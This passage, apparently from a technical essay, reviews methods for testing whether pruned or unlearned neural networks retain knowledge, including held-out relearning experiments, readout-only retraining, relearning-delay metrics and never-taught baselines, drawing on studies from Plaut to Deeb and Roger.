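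Such a small change can add little new knowledge, so most of the regained ability was probably still in the frozen weights, and pruning had mainly disturbed the scale of the signals between layers. Restricting retraining in this way could help reveal residual knowledge of a concept. It isn't conclusive, because training only the normalisation settings can give even a network with random, frozen weights significant accuracy, according to a 2020 finding cited in *PERP*. An experimenter would need such a network as a baseline to see how much the few trainable weights can learn by themselves.

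The most restricted version retrains only the readout, the final layer that turns activations into answers. Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026) did this with a model loosely based on the brain in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*. The model has a core of 64 recurrent units, which feed their activity back to themselves at each time step, and a separate module inspired by the cerebellum. The module receives the core's activity and the current input and sends back a correction.

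The model reads a string of zeros and ones. In one task, it outputs whether the last digit matches the digit a set number of steps earlier. In the other, called parity, it outputs whether the number of ones among the last N digits is odd or even. Voce and colleagues silenced only the trained module's output. Accuracy fell by an average of 37 percentage points on matching and 45 on parity, where it ended near chance.

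They then retrained only the readout, to check whether it was simply mismatched to the core's altered activity. Accuracy on matching partly recovered at longer delays but stayed well below the intact model's, and accuracy on parity hardly improved. They used only three random seeds, but the remaining gaps were large.

A second measurement helps explain the failure. Voce and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the correct answer from the core's final activity. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the module silenced, the classifier scored 0.582 on matching with N = 12 and 0.671 on parity with N = 6. The core's activity still carried a little information about the answer, but a linear readout could not use it well.

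Voce and colleagues conclude that the model depended on the module. The model did rely on it as trained, but retraining only the readout cannot show that the module was irreplaceable, because the core could not adapt. In the same study, recurrent networks without the module learned both tasks, though more slowly and with larger cores to match the number of weights. Retraining the damaged model's core might therefore have restored much of its performance.

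Retraining only the output end was not enough in any of the three kinds of network, so recovery required changes to how earlier layers represented the input. None of these experiments removed concept neurons, and the result could differ for place names. In DistilBERT, a readout for the usual nine CoNLL-2003 labels has only about 7,000 weights. If retraining those weights alone restored the score while the pruned activations stayed at zero, the surviving neurons must already have separated place names from other words. If the score did not recover, the information might be gone, or a linear readout might be unable to extract it. Retraining the later layers one at a time, from the output backwards, would then show how much of the network has to change before the score returns.

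## Retraining on some items and testing on others

A network that regains its score after retraining may just have relearned the same material. To rule this out, researchers can split what the network knew into two parts, damage the network, then retrain it on one part and test it on the other. If its score on the held-out part rises, the gain cannot come from relearning those items, because the retraining did not include them.

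The score could still rise either because some knowledge of the held-out items survived the damage and became usable again, or because the retrained items contained clues to them. The design therefore works better when the items give no clues to one another, as with the birth dates of unrelated people. Holding out "Paris" while retraining on thousands of other place names would not show whether a network had kept the category of place names, because the other names teach the category.

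### Damaged networks that read words

*Learning and relearning in Boltzmann machines* (Hinton and Sejnowski, 1986) describes an early version of the experiment. It used a Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the other units. The network learned to turn 20 three-letter words into meanings, using 30 units for the letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for features of meaning. Hinton and Sejnowski damaged the trained network and retrained it on 18 of the words, and its performance on the other two improved as well. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Plaut, 1992) cites this as an early case in which retraining a network after noise was added to its weights also improved performance on items left out of the retraining.

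Plaut used a larger network that read 40 words of three or four letters. Signals passed from 28 letter units through 40 intermediate units to 68 units that represented features of meaning. Additional "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units to refine a rough initial output into the exact meaning. Plaut removed connections between units rather than concept neurons. He tested two locations, removing enough connections that damage at either location lowered accuracy to about 20%.

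After each lesion, he divided the words into two sets of 20 with equal numbers of correct answers. He retrained the network on one set for 50 passes, tested it on the other, then swapped the sets and repeated the run. The table gives averages over 20 lesions at each location.

| Connections damaged | Share removed | Passes until retrained words exceeded 90% | Accuracy on held-out words |
|---|---|---|---|
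| Clean-up units to meaning units | 50% | Under 20 | Rose from 20% to 68% |
| Letter units to intermediate units | 30% | Over 40 | No significant change |

Plaut also measured the held-out words' improvement as a share of the retrained words' improvement. This share was 61% after damage to the clean-up connections, 24% after damage to the connections between the intermediate and meaning units, and about zero after damage near the letters.

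He attributes the difference to how regular a task each set of connections performs. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a weight change that helps with "cat" will probably help with "dog". The connections near the letters have to separate words that look alike but mean different things, such as "cat" and "cot". No general rule does this, so repairing the connections for one word does little for others.

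The two kinds of damage caused the same initial loss on the same task, but one network regained most of the held-out words while the other regained none. The result of a held-out test therefore depends heavily on where the damage is, which is another reason to match a random control by layer.

Plaut wanted to explain why therapy helps some people with brain damage read words they haven't practised, while others improve only on the words they practised. In a 1989 study by Coltheart and Byng, a man who had trouble reading after a fall practised 12 of 24 words containing "-ough". Afterwards he read all 12 practised words correctly, up from 4, and 7 of the other 12, up from 1. His scores had been stable before the therapy, so natural healing is unlikely to explain the improvement. Plaut's results suggest that patients may respond differently because their damage is in different places, but simulations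 of networks cannot confirm this hypothesis about people.

The choice of items to retrain also matters. In another simulation, Plaut created 100 artificial words whose meanings were either close to a common prototype (typical) or far from it (atypical). He removed a quarter of the connections from the intermediate units to the meaning units, which lowered accuracy to 35.6%, and then retrained the network on half of the typical words or half of the atypical words. Retraining on atypical words helped the held-out words more, mainly because retraining on typical words made the network significantly worse at the atypical ones.

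Plaut compares the words to points scattered around a centre. The average of the outlying points is close to the centre, but the average of the central points is far from the outliers. Similarly, if an experimenter retrained a network on famous cities and tested it on obscure villages, the score on the villages could fall even though the network had kept some knowledge of them. Repeating the test with several random splits of the items would reduce this risk.

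### Recovery and generalisation

Plaut uses "generalization" for any improvement on words left out of retraining. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, divide this improvement into recovery, which depends on the network having originally learned the held-out items, and generalisation, which comes from similarities between the retrained and held-out items. A network that had never learned the held-out items would also benefit from generalisation.

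In an invented example, a damaged network's accuracy on held-out items rises from 20% to 50% after retraining on other items. A new network trained only on those other items scores 35% on the held-out items. Generalisation could account for half of the 30-point rise if the new network is a fair comparison and would have scored 20% without training. If it would have scored zero, the calculation is more complicated, because the damaged network's initial 20% may include some of the same general knowledge.

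Atkins and Murre looked for evidence of recovery in the weights using vector similarity, which treats all of a network's weights as one long list and compares the list at different times. When they varied the learning conditions, the networks that recovered more were those whose weights moved further back towards the values they had after the original training. In networks with hidden units (units between the input and the output), recovery occurred even without generalisation.

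If retraining only taught the network general rules, there would be no particular reason for its weights to approach their original values. If they do, that is evidence that the network is regaining old knowledge. If they don't, that is weaker evidence against it, because many different sets of weights can give the same answers, and the network could regain its old knowledge with new weights.

### Why relearning some items can restore others

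In a simple network we can calculate how much relearning some items should help with others. Suppose that a network has n weights, collected in a vector w, and no hidden units. For an input x it gives the answer w · x. After the original training, its weights are w₀ and every answer is right. Random damage v moves the weights to:

w₁ = w₀ + v

Since w₀ · x is the right answer, the squared error on an item is now (v · x)².

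Retraining on an item changes the weights by a multiple of its input. Retraining on k items can therefore move the weights only in directions that combine their k inputs. It stops when all k answers are right, which happens when the remaining displacement is perpendicular to all k inputs. Together these facts determine where the weights end up:

w₂ = w₀ + (I − P) v

Here P is the projection onto the span of the k inputs, and I − P keeps only the component perpendicular to it. Retraining removes the part of the damage that affected the retrained items and leaves the rest.

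If the damage is equally likely to point in any direction, its squared length is on average spread evenly over n dimensions. With k independent inputs, retraining removes k of these dimensions, so:

E|(I − P) v|² = (1 − k/n) E|v|²

The expected squared error on a held-out item falls by the same factor if its input points in a random direction unrelated to the others:

error after retraining / error before retraining = 1 − k/n

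In a network with 100 weights, relearning 40 independent items reduces the expected squared error on the others to 60% of its previous value. The weights' root-mean-square distance from their old values, w₀, falls to √0.6, or about 77%, of what it was.

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, prove a slightly different form of this result, which gives the expected fall in error per held-out item. They assume that the network has at least as many weights as items. They also prove that held-out items are more likely to improve than to get worse. In simulations with two weights and two items, the held-out item improved 68% of the time. The probability of improvement approaches 1 as the network grows, if the numbers of retrained and held-out items each remain a fixed share of the number of weights.

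Retraining helps some held-out items more than the average and others less. For a held-out input, the expected share of the error that retraining removes equals the share of the input's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the inputs used in retraining. An input perpendicular to all of them gets no benefit.

Spare weights also reduce the effect. Relearning 90 items removes 90% of the expected error on the rest in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in one with 1,000. Stone and Jupp conclude that "pruning" would strengthen the effect, but they use the word for removing redundant weights, not weights the network relied on.

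They also consider a control in which the damaged network learns entirely new items. On average, this improves performance on the old items no more than relearning the same number of old items does, and normally less, because w₀ gives the right answers for the old items but usually not for the new ones. Learning the new items still removes part of the random damage, but it also moves the weights towards answers the network never knew. Stone, Hunkin and Hornby had earlier used a similar control with people. The participants learned the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard, forgot some of them and relearned a portion. They then remembered more of the others too.

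Stone and Jupp's result is hard to reconcile with Atkins and Murre's finding that recovery without generalisation distinguishes networks with hidden units from those without. Stone and Jupp's network has no hidden units and its random inputs share no pattern, but it still recovers. The two studies may differ in the kind of damage or in the number of items relative to weights. Stone and Jupp's proof holds under its assumptions, which include isotropic damage (equally likely to point in any direction).

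### Why pruning is different

Pruning violates two of the assumptions behind the 1 − k/n rule. First, its damage is related to the items from the start, rather than random in direction. Setting weights to zero changes them by exactly minus their old values, and an experimenter who targets a concept chooses weights that were important for those items.

The other problem arises in masked retraining, in which the removed weights stay at zero. Just after pruning, the surviving weights still have their original values, so retraining can only move them away from those values. Atkins and Murre's sign of recovery, weights moving back toward their original values, therefore cannot appear, even if the network regains every held-out item.

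The result of retraining depends on whether the pruned weights are held at zero. In a hypothetical linear network with two weights, pruning changes the weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The experimenter then retrains the network on the input (1, 1), for which the right answer is 2. Ordinary retraining moves the weights to the nearest solution, (1.5, 0.5). If the second weight is held at zero, the only solution is (2, 0).

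| Held-out input and right answer | Squared error after pruning | After ordinary retraining | After masked retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8), answer 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| (1, −1), answer 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Both kinds of retraining help with the held-out item that resembles the retrained one. For the dissimilar item, ordinary retraining leaves the error unchanged, while masked retraining makes it four times as large. Masked retraining doubles the surviving weight to make up for the removed one, which works only when the two weights' inputs have about the same value. Improvement on held-out items in a masked network therefore depends on consistent relationships between the surviving weights' inputs and what the removed weights used to contribute.

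cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, an informal reconstruction of Hinton and Sejnowski's experiment, fits this account. It used a network of the same size but trained it by ordinary gradient descent. The experimenters set half of the weights to zero, held them there, and retrained the network on 18 of its 20 words. Over 30 runs, the network's average accuracy on the meaning features of the two held-out words rose from 80.5% to 82.5%. Changes in individual runs ranged from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 15, with a standard deviation of 5.9, so the results are only just compatible with a true average change of zero.

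The small improvement also depended on similarities between words. The experimenters had built the meanings from the same four patterns, so most held-out words shared features with many retrained ones. When the meanings were random and unrelated, the held-out words did not recover at all. When the experimenters increased retraining from 50 passes to 200, the average gain of 2 points became a loss of 5.

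This is weak evidence, because nobody appears to have reviewed the work and the experimenters searched for settings that produced recovery. They describe the 1986 recovery as nearly perfect but give no figure, which makes the difference between the two experiments hard to judge. Some of the difference may come from the learning method, as they suggest, or from the kind of damage. Plaut describes the earlier damage as noise, which would have left the weights close enough to their old values for retraining to restore them.

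Plaut's results show that a network can regain many held-out items after losing connections outright. With half of the clean-up connections removed, retraining on other words raised accuracy on the held-out words by 48 percentage points. His explanation is that similar words need similar clean-up, and a masked network would need the same kind of regularity to regain held-out items.

### Held-out facts in language models

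Deeb and Roger applied the design to large language models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They removed knowledge by unlearning rather than by pruning neurons. One of their three methods trained the model to do badly on the unwanted facts while keeping its performance on other material. Another disrupted the model's activations on the unwanted material, and the third trained the model on wrong answers.

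Three of their question sets covered facts the model learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, academic and professional subjects, and hazardous knowledge. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions each. After applying unlearning to all five, they retrained the model on four parts (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with a different part held out.

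The researchers tried to keep the parts of each question set independent. For the academic questions, each part covered different subjects, so a model might be retrained on some fields and tested on another. For the hazardous-knowledge questions, they removed near-duplicates and questions that tested a general skill, which cut the set from 3,260 questions to 785. Otherwise, the questions used for retraining could have given away some of the held-out answers.

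When unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, retraining brought accuracy on the held-out questions to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This held for all three methods and all three sets. Most of the knowledge had evidently remained in the weights.

Guessing inflates this ratio, because the questions had four options and a model that guessed would get 25% right. If the original model scored 80% after retraining, an unlearned model at 88% of that level would score about 70%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model would have about 45 of the original's 55 percentage points, or about 83%. Deeb and Roger also chose the best of several training settings by accuracy on the held-out questions. This inflates the scores somewhat, but the effect on the ratio is small if they chose the original model's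 settings the same way.

Unlearning probably damaged many facts in the same way, so undoing the damage for some facts undid it for the rest. Random damage of the kind Stone and Jupp analysed cannot explain such a large recovery. In a linear network with 8 billion weights, relearning 628 independent items would remove less than one ten-millionth of the expected error on the others. A language model is not linear and a question is not a single input, but those differences could not plausibly explain so wide a gap.

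The linear network can also show the effect of such shared damage. Suppose every input has the form that Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, use in a simple model of memory:

x = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is a direction common to all the items, e is a direction specific to one item, and α sets how much the items have in common. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, which is nearly true of random directions in a large network. If the damage lies entirely along μ, the projection used above gives, for a held-out item:

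error after retraining / error before retraining = ((1 − α) / (1 − α + αk))²

With α = 0.5, relearning nine items leaves (0.5 / 5)², or 1%, of the error on every other item, regardless of the number of weights. If the damage were random, relearning nine items in a network with 1,000 weights would leave 99.1% of the error. A large recovery on held-out facts is therefore a sign that the damage had a common component, but it does not show how much fact-specific damage the network could repair.

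Deeb and Roger's fourth set, which paired invented people with random years of birth, gave a different result. The model first had to learn these birth years by fine-tuning. After two of the unlearning methods, the recovery ratio on held-out birth years was below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, guessing alone would give a ratio of about 25%, so little of the knowledge had returned. The ratio was still high for the method that disrupts activations.

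These facts were independent of each other. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, its accuracy on the held-out ones reached at most 31.2%, not far above chance. But a small flaw in the data still affected the outcome. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the facts after unlearning. Removing the duplicates reversed this result for two of the methods.

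A further experiment shows that the test can detect birthdays that a model still holds. Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to only the first half of the model's layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays did not change. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised it to 83% on the held-out ones. This result makes it more likely that unlearning removed the facts in the two cases where retraining failed to recover them, but it doesn't prove it, because ordinary unlearning may hide facts in ways that this artificial setup did not reproduce.

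Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had changed the model only superficially, so that unlearning could easily reverse the change. If so, a pruned network's failure to recover facts it learned through fine-tuning may not show that it would also fail to recover knowledge from its original training. They also point out that retraining might fail to recover facts that were each hidden in a different place in the model. Pruning could have a similar effect if it removed a different small piece of the network's knowledge about each item. So although a rise in performance on independent held-out facts is good evidence that knowledge remained, the lack of a rise is much weaker evidence that it was gone.

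### The wording of the questions

Retrained and held-out questions can be similar in form even when their subjects are unrelated. Deeb and Roger's questions about years, for example, all asked when an event happened. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that similar form can matter more than a shared subject. Like Deeb and Roger, they studied unlearning instead of pruning.

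One experiment used a version of Llama 2 that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers made the model unlearn ten of the authors, retrained it on one of two sets of questions, and then tested whether it could give the ten authors' full names. A typical test question gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where a named author was born. The other set asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but for authors the model had not unlearned.

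To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

Turning "cough" into "rough" takes one edit in five letters, so the two words have a similarity of 0.8. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set with the same wording and 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

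With all three unlearning methods that Yoon and colleagues tried, retraining on questions in the same wording restored more of the forgotten names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of one method, questions about the same authors restored no names, however long the retraining lasted, while questions in the same wording restored names after a few updates. This is striking because the set about the same authors contained the names that the model had to produce.

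The two sets of questions also differed in what they asked for. The questions with the same wording asked for the same kind of fact, a person's name. Most of the others asked for something else, and some reversed the question, giving the name and asking for the birthplace. The experiment therefore does not cleanly separate the effect of grammar from the effect of practice at retrieving names. Counting character edits does not separate them either, because questions that ask for the same thing tend to use the same words.

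Yoon and colleagues also re-examined earlier results that seemed to show that a shared topic was the main cause of recovery. The earlier experimenters had trained each model for one pass over its retraining set, but the sets differed in size, so the models received different numbers of updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score during retraining, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the character did.

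Taking the best score can overstate recovery, since a curve that fluctuates has more chances to reach a high point. Even so, the filler result matters for held-out tests, because if filler restores as much performance as relevant material, the retrained items may not have taught the model anything about the subject. They may only have undone a general tendency not to answer.

Similar question wording does not explain why a pruned model retrained on some facts recovers other, independent ones. Practice with a question's wording cannot supply the right year for an event, so the year must have come from the model's weights. But such practice can change how much of its surviving knowledge the model shows. Two experimenters who tested the same pruned network could report very different recoveries because one retrained it with the wording of the test and the other did not.

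A control could also test Salim and colleagues' suggestion that a pruned model may have kept its knowledge but lost the ability to answer coherently. If the test is on capital cities, the experimenter would retrain another copy of the pruned network on questions with the same wording about an unrelated subject, such as the chemical symbols of metals. If this copy recovers the capitals as well as the copy retrained on capitals does, pruning probably disrupted how the network answers, and the recovery is little evidence that other neurons took over knowledge of capitals.

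### Recovery while learning only new facts

Palit and colleagues observed a language model regain old facts without retraining on any of them. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) on biographies of invented people in two groups, A and B. Each group had its own half of the possible answers to each question, such as home towns. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from group B's half.

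Recall of the facts about group A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as the model learned them, and later declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, the model forgot both groups gradually, and recall did not return. Palit and colleagues did not prune the model, but an experimenter who saw a similar rise in a pruned one could easily attribute it to the old items included in retraining. Stone and Jupp's control, in which the damaged network learns only new items, would reveal the mistake.

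To find out what had happened, Palit and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the old facts before and during the new training. For each fact a they took the activations h_a that the final layer uses to choose an answer, and split their change into two parts:

h_a(t) − h_a(0) = common shift + ε_a(t)

The common shift is the average change over all the old facts of the same type, and ε_a is the rest of the change for fact a. For example, if the activations for one fact change from (1, 4) to (6, 5) and those for another change from (3, 2) to (8, 1), the changes are (5, 1) and (5, −1). The common shift is then (5, 0) and the remainders are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so both changes are large but mostly shared.

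In the transformer, the common shift grew quickly, peaked around the lowest point of the collapse and then partly reversed. The changes specific to each fact grew more slowly but eventually exceeded it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the change from the model's scores for each possible answer, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The collapse had therefore kept the model from retrieving the facts without erasing what distinguished them.

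The proposed explanation for the return of the old facts is normalisation, which rescales the activations to a fixed size before the final layer. At first, the common shift helps the model favour the right half of the answers. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, a large common shift makes them harder to tell apart, because rescaling shrinks the part of the activations that distinguishes one fact from another. Training then reduces the shift, and the old facts become readable again. In a simpler model without normalisation, the shift never reversed and the old facts stayed lost.

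Recall of the old facts recovered less reliably in OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights that had learned those facts from real text. It recovered when the new facts concerned invented people with random answers, but kept falling when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues then removed a single direction from the change in each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts in both cases. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A model can therefore fail to recover held-out facts during training even though most of them are still in its weights. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

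If a neuron's activations on two items are 2.9 and 3.1, pruning it by setting it to zero changes them by −2.9 and −3.1. Most of this change is a shift of −3.0 common to both items, and the remaining 0.1 and −0.1 are specific to each item. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average would avoid the common shift. When a neuron's activations vary widely between items, pruning removes more of what distinguishes the items, and correcting the common shift cannot restore it.

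An experimenter could extend this to the whole recovery curve by recording the activations for held-out items in the original network, just after pruning, and after retraining. If retraining mainly reverses a shift common to all items and the remainders are small, the network has probably regained access to its old representation. If the remainders are large, the network may have built a new representation, or it may have rotated the old one, moving each item by a different amount. Comparing the distances between items helps distinguish these cases, because a rotation leaves the distances unchanged.

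Lo and colleagues instead compared the words that most affected each neuron before and after retraining. This can show that a neuron has changed its role, but not whether the surviving neurons together represent the items as the original network did. Comparing the distances between items' representations in the original and retrained networks would be more informative, especially for held-out items. The old distances between retrained items might return because the same examples produced the same solution again. If the held-out items are independent of the retrained ones, nothing in the retraining data would restore their old distances, so a close match would suggest that their arrangement had survived pruning.

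## Calibrating the test on models with a known history

To judge whether a pruned network recovers quickly, the experimenter needs to compare it with a model known never to have learned the concept, which shows how long learning from nothing takes. If the pruned network regains its score in fewer updates, some knowledge may have survived the pruning, but if both need about 200 updates, the recovery is no evidence of that. A second model, which learned the concept in neurons chosen beforehand, lets the experimenter check the test's result against a known answer.

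### Models never taught the concept

An experimenter makes a never-taught model by training a second network in the same way as the original, but without the material that teaches the concept. The second network should then lose as many neurons from each layer as the original did, so that both are the same size when they get the same retraining. If the original's score rises much sooner, something useful for the concept probably survived the pruning.

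Lo and colleagues' place-name experiment allows a rough comparison of this kind. Before its original fine-tuning, DistilBERT had trained on large amounts of ordinary text, but not on marking names. Fine-tuning brought it to an F1 of 0.937 in three epochs, whereas the pruned network had reached only 0.928 after eight, so the "rapid" recovery was no faster than learning the task for the first time. Having fewer working neurons may have slowed the pruned network, but these figures don't show that it had a head start.

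### Relearning convergence delay

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* reduces a whole relearning curve to one number. The relearning convergence delay is the total amount by which a model's error exceeds the lowest achievable error while it relearns the forgotten data:

delay = ∫₀^∞ [Φ(T(θ, D, t), D) − Φ(θ_D, D)] dt

Here D is the forgotten data, θ is the model's weights when relearning starts, and T(θ, D, t) is the weights after training on D for time t. θ_D is the weights of a model fully trained on D, and Φ is the error. Since training has to stop at some point, in practice a sum over a fixed number of steps replaces the integral. For image classifiers, the experimenters retrained the model on the forgotten images for 100 epochs and added up the share of them it misclassified at each epoch.

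One comparison gave these delays:

| How the model was made | Delay | Share of the never-taught delay |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch without the data | 44.91 | 100% |
| Unlearned by giving the data random labels | 30.82 | 69% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB, which pushes predictions on the data away from the original model's | 8.37 | 19% |
| Unlearned by further training on the other data | 4.32 | 10% |

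Over the 100 epochs, the never-taught model misclassified an average of about 45% of the images, and the model that had only trained further on other data misclassified about 4%. A delay of 30.82 is well below the never-taught model's delay. Without that comparison, it might look like complete forgetting, since it is more than seven times the smallest delay.

The delay depends on how badly the model starts as well as how quickly it improves. If the lowest achievable error equals the original model's error, then:

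delay = initial loss × Σ (1 − normalised recovery at epoch t)

Suppose one network starts 0.8 above the lowest error and removes 10% of the remaining excess at each epoch. Another starts 0.4 above it and removes 5%. Both have a delay of 8 (0.8 / 0.1 and 0.4 / 0.05), although the first removes its excess at twice the rate. Dividing the delay by the initial excess distinguishes them, giving 10 for the first and 20 for the second.

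A long delay can also come from general damage. SalUn, an unlearning method that alters only the weights most affected by the forgotten data, produced long delays on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. But when the experimenters used SalUn to make a model forget a random 30% of the training images, the model's accuracy on the rest was 57%, compared with 93% for the never-taught model. Such a model may relearn slowly because it has become worse at learning or recognising images in general.

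The paper's theory has a similar weakness. For a bowl-shaped loss L and plain gradient descent, it derives an upper limit:

delay ≤ (λ₁ / λ_d) × (L at the start − lowest L)

λ₁ and λ_d are the loss's steepest and gentlest curvatures. Gradient descent is slow when they differ greatly, because a step small enough for the steep direction makes little progress in the gentle one. The paper's own unlearning method therefore tries to raise this ratio, by mixing a little random noise into the weights at every step. But raising an upper limit need not raise the delay itself, and noise can make a network harder to train on anything.

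The results for image generators show that the theory may not carry over to other training methods. The experimenters made versions of Stable Diffusion forget how to draw nudity, then retrained them to draw it using the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent. The paper's two components were meant to delay relearning, but they shortened the delay from 538.0 to 517.2 when added to an existing unlearning method, and from 530.4 to 506.5 when added to SalUn.

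### Recovering a class that the model never learned

A model can show a surprising amount of apparent recovery on a class it was never taught. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) trained image classifiers without one of the classes, so their accuracy on it was 0%. They then froze everything except the final layer and tried two quick ways of adding the class. They did not prune any neurons.

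One method, from earlier work, averages the activations for five real pictures of the class and uses the average to set the class's weights in the final layer. Dehghani and colleagues' own method uses no pictures. It feeds random activations into the final layer and keeps the ones classified most confidently, along with the layer's labels for them. It labels the least confident ones as the missing class, then trains the final layer on both groups.

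The table gives the never-taught models' accuracy on real test pictures of the missing class. Each entry is an average over ten classes, with the lowest and highest accuracies in brackets. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Network and images | After five real pictures | After random activations only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10.5% (2.9–17.8) | 32.7% (12.2–54.1) |
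| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 39.6% (21–69) | 46.7% (26–80) |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 4.2% (0–42) | 39.4% (22–50) |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 65.9% (19.6–89.4) | 12.4% (1.0–39.8) |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 69.9% (39–86) | 23.3% (4–54) |
| ViT-B/16, TinyImageNet | 84.6% (72–100) | 84.6% (58–100) |

On CIFAR-100, five pictures raised the vision transformer's accuracy on one class from 0% to 86%, while its average accuracy on the other classes fell by about half a percentage point. The frozen layers had learned shapes and textures from the other 99 classes, and these evidently also distinguished the new one.

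The TinyImageNet figures for the vision transformer need more caution. The original network scored 89% on this dataset, far more than such networks usually reach when trained on it alone, so it was probably pretrained on a larger dataset. If that dataset was ImageNet, the source of TinyImageNet's pictures, then the "never-taught" model had already seen the class. This is less of a concern for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, because its accuracy of about 95% is normal for training from scratch.

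It may seem odd that random activations can teach a class at all. Dehghani and colleagues' analysis of a single update to the final layer helps explain it. A class's margin over another class is the difference between their scores for a picture. On average, one update changes the missing class's margin on real pictures by:

change in margin = η (μ_S · μ_E + r)

Here η is the learning rate, μ_S is the average of the random activations labelled as the missing class, μ_E is the average activation for real pictures of that class, and r is a correction that is often small. The margin rises if the two averages point in roughly the same direction, which can happen even if the network has never trained on the class.

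The final layer may also be learning to assign anything unfamiliar to the missing class. Dehghani and colleagues found that networks were much less confident about pictures of the missing class than about pictures they classified correctly, so this rule would often work. It would fail if several classes were missing, because unfamiliarity alone doesn't show which of them a picture belongs to. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation. With five or ten classes missing, random activations restored none of the never-taught model's accuracy on them, while five real pictures per class restored 8.2% and 10.6% respectively.

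Dehghani and colleagues account for what a never-taught model can do by subtracting its relearning score from the unlearned model's score for the same class. The difference is the excess score. The relearning score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy gained on the missing class and 1 minus the accuracy lost on the others. The never-taught ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of 0.80 on its best CIFAR-100 class and lost about 0.076 on the others, so its score was 2 × 0.80 × 0.924 / (0.80 + 0.924), or 0.86. It had no knowledge of the class to recover, so a score that high in an unlearned model would not by itself be strong evidence that knowledge had survived.

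The next table compares unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, after relearning from random activations. Before relearning, the average accuracy on the forgotten class was below 1.2% in every row.

| Model | Average accuracy on the class | Largest excess score among ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Never taught | 32.7% | – |
| Further training on other classes | 32.0% | +0.18 |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | +0.12 |
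| Negative Gradient+ | 23.1% | +0.11 |
| DELETE | 95.2% | +0.75 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | +0.77 |

DELETE and Bad Teacher clearly left the class in the frozen layers. The smaller positive scores are weaker evidence, because Dehghani and colleagues report the largest excess among ten classes, and at least one of the ten will often exceed the reference by chance. After further training or SCRUB, the models had about the same average accuracy as the never-taught one. Negative Gradient+, which trains the model to do badly on the forgotten class and well on the others, made the class harder to relearn than to learn from scratch. Slow relearning can therefore result from the removal method, and does not show that a model has returned to the state of one that never knew the class.

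The same caution applies to retraining only the readout of a pruned place-name network. A high score would not show that the surviving neurons learned to separate place names from other words during the original place-name training, because a network without that training might separate them too.

A never-taught model's abilities depend on what its training left out. *Source-Free Class Relearning* left out a whole class. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) also made models forget individual pictures. They used a model trained from scratch without the deleted data as their standard, and their measures included accuracy after relearning. On CIFAR-100, a small convolutional network that had never seen the deleted pictures still classified 69.5% of them correctly, because it had learned the same classes from other pictures. A high score on such pictures, even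 before retraining, therefore doesn't show that a model remembers them.

Two models can also have similar scores without holding the same information. In the same test, the model unlearned with SalUn scored 74.9% on the deleted pictures, close to the never-taught model's score. Vahedifar and colleagues then tried to distinguish each unlearned model from the never-taught one by its confidence on individual pictures. Their attack's area under the ROC curve was 0.89 for SalUn and 0.55 for their own method, even though the model unlearned with their method scored 95.6% on the deleted pictures. Likewise, a pruned model's recovery curve may match a never-taught model's on the score the experimenter chose to plot while other traces of the concept remain.

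### Concepts placed in chosen neurons

Running the test on a model that was never taught the concept shows what result to expect when there is nothing to recover, but not whether the test can detect dependence on particular neurons. To check that, an experimenter can train a model to hold a concept in neurons chosen in advance, prune exactly those neurons, and see whether the test detects the dependence.

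Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, built small networks of this kind. Their networks compress a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. Each of these numbers is the activation of one unit, and the network scales the list z to a length of 1. To confine pure red to the first unit, they added a penalty during training for colours labelled as red:

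penalty = 1 − z · v

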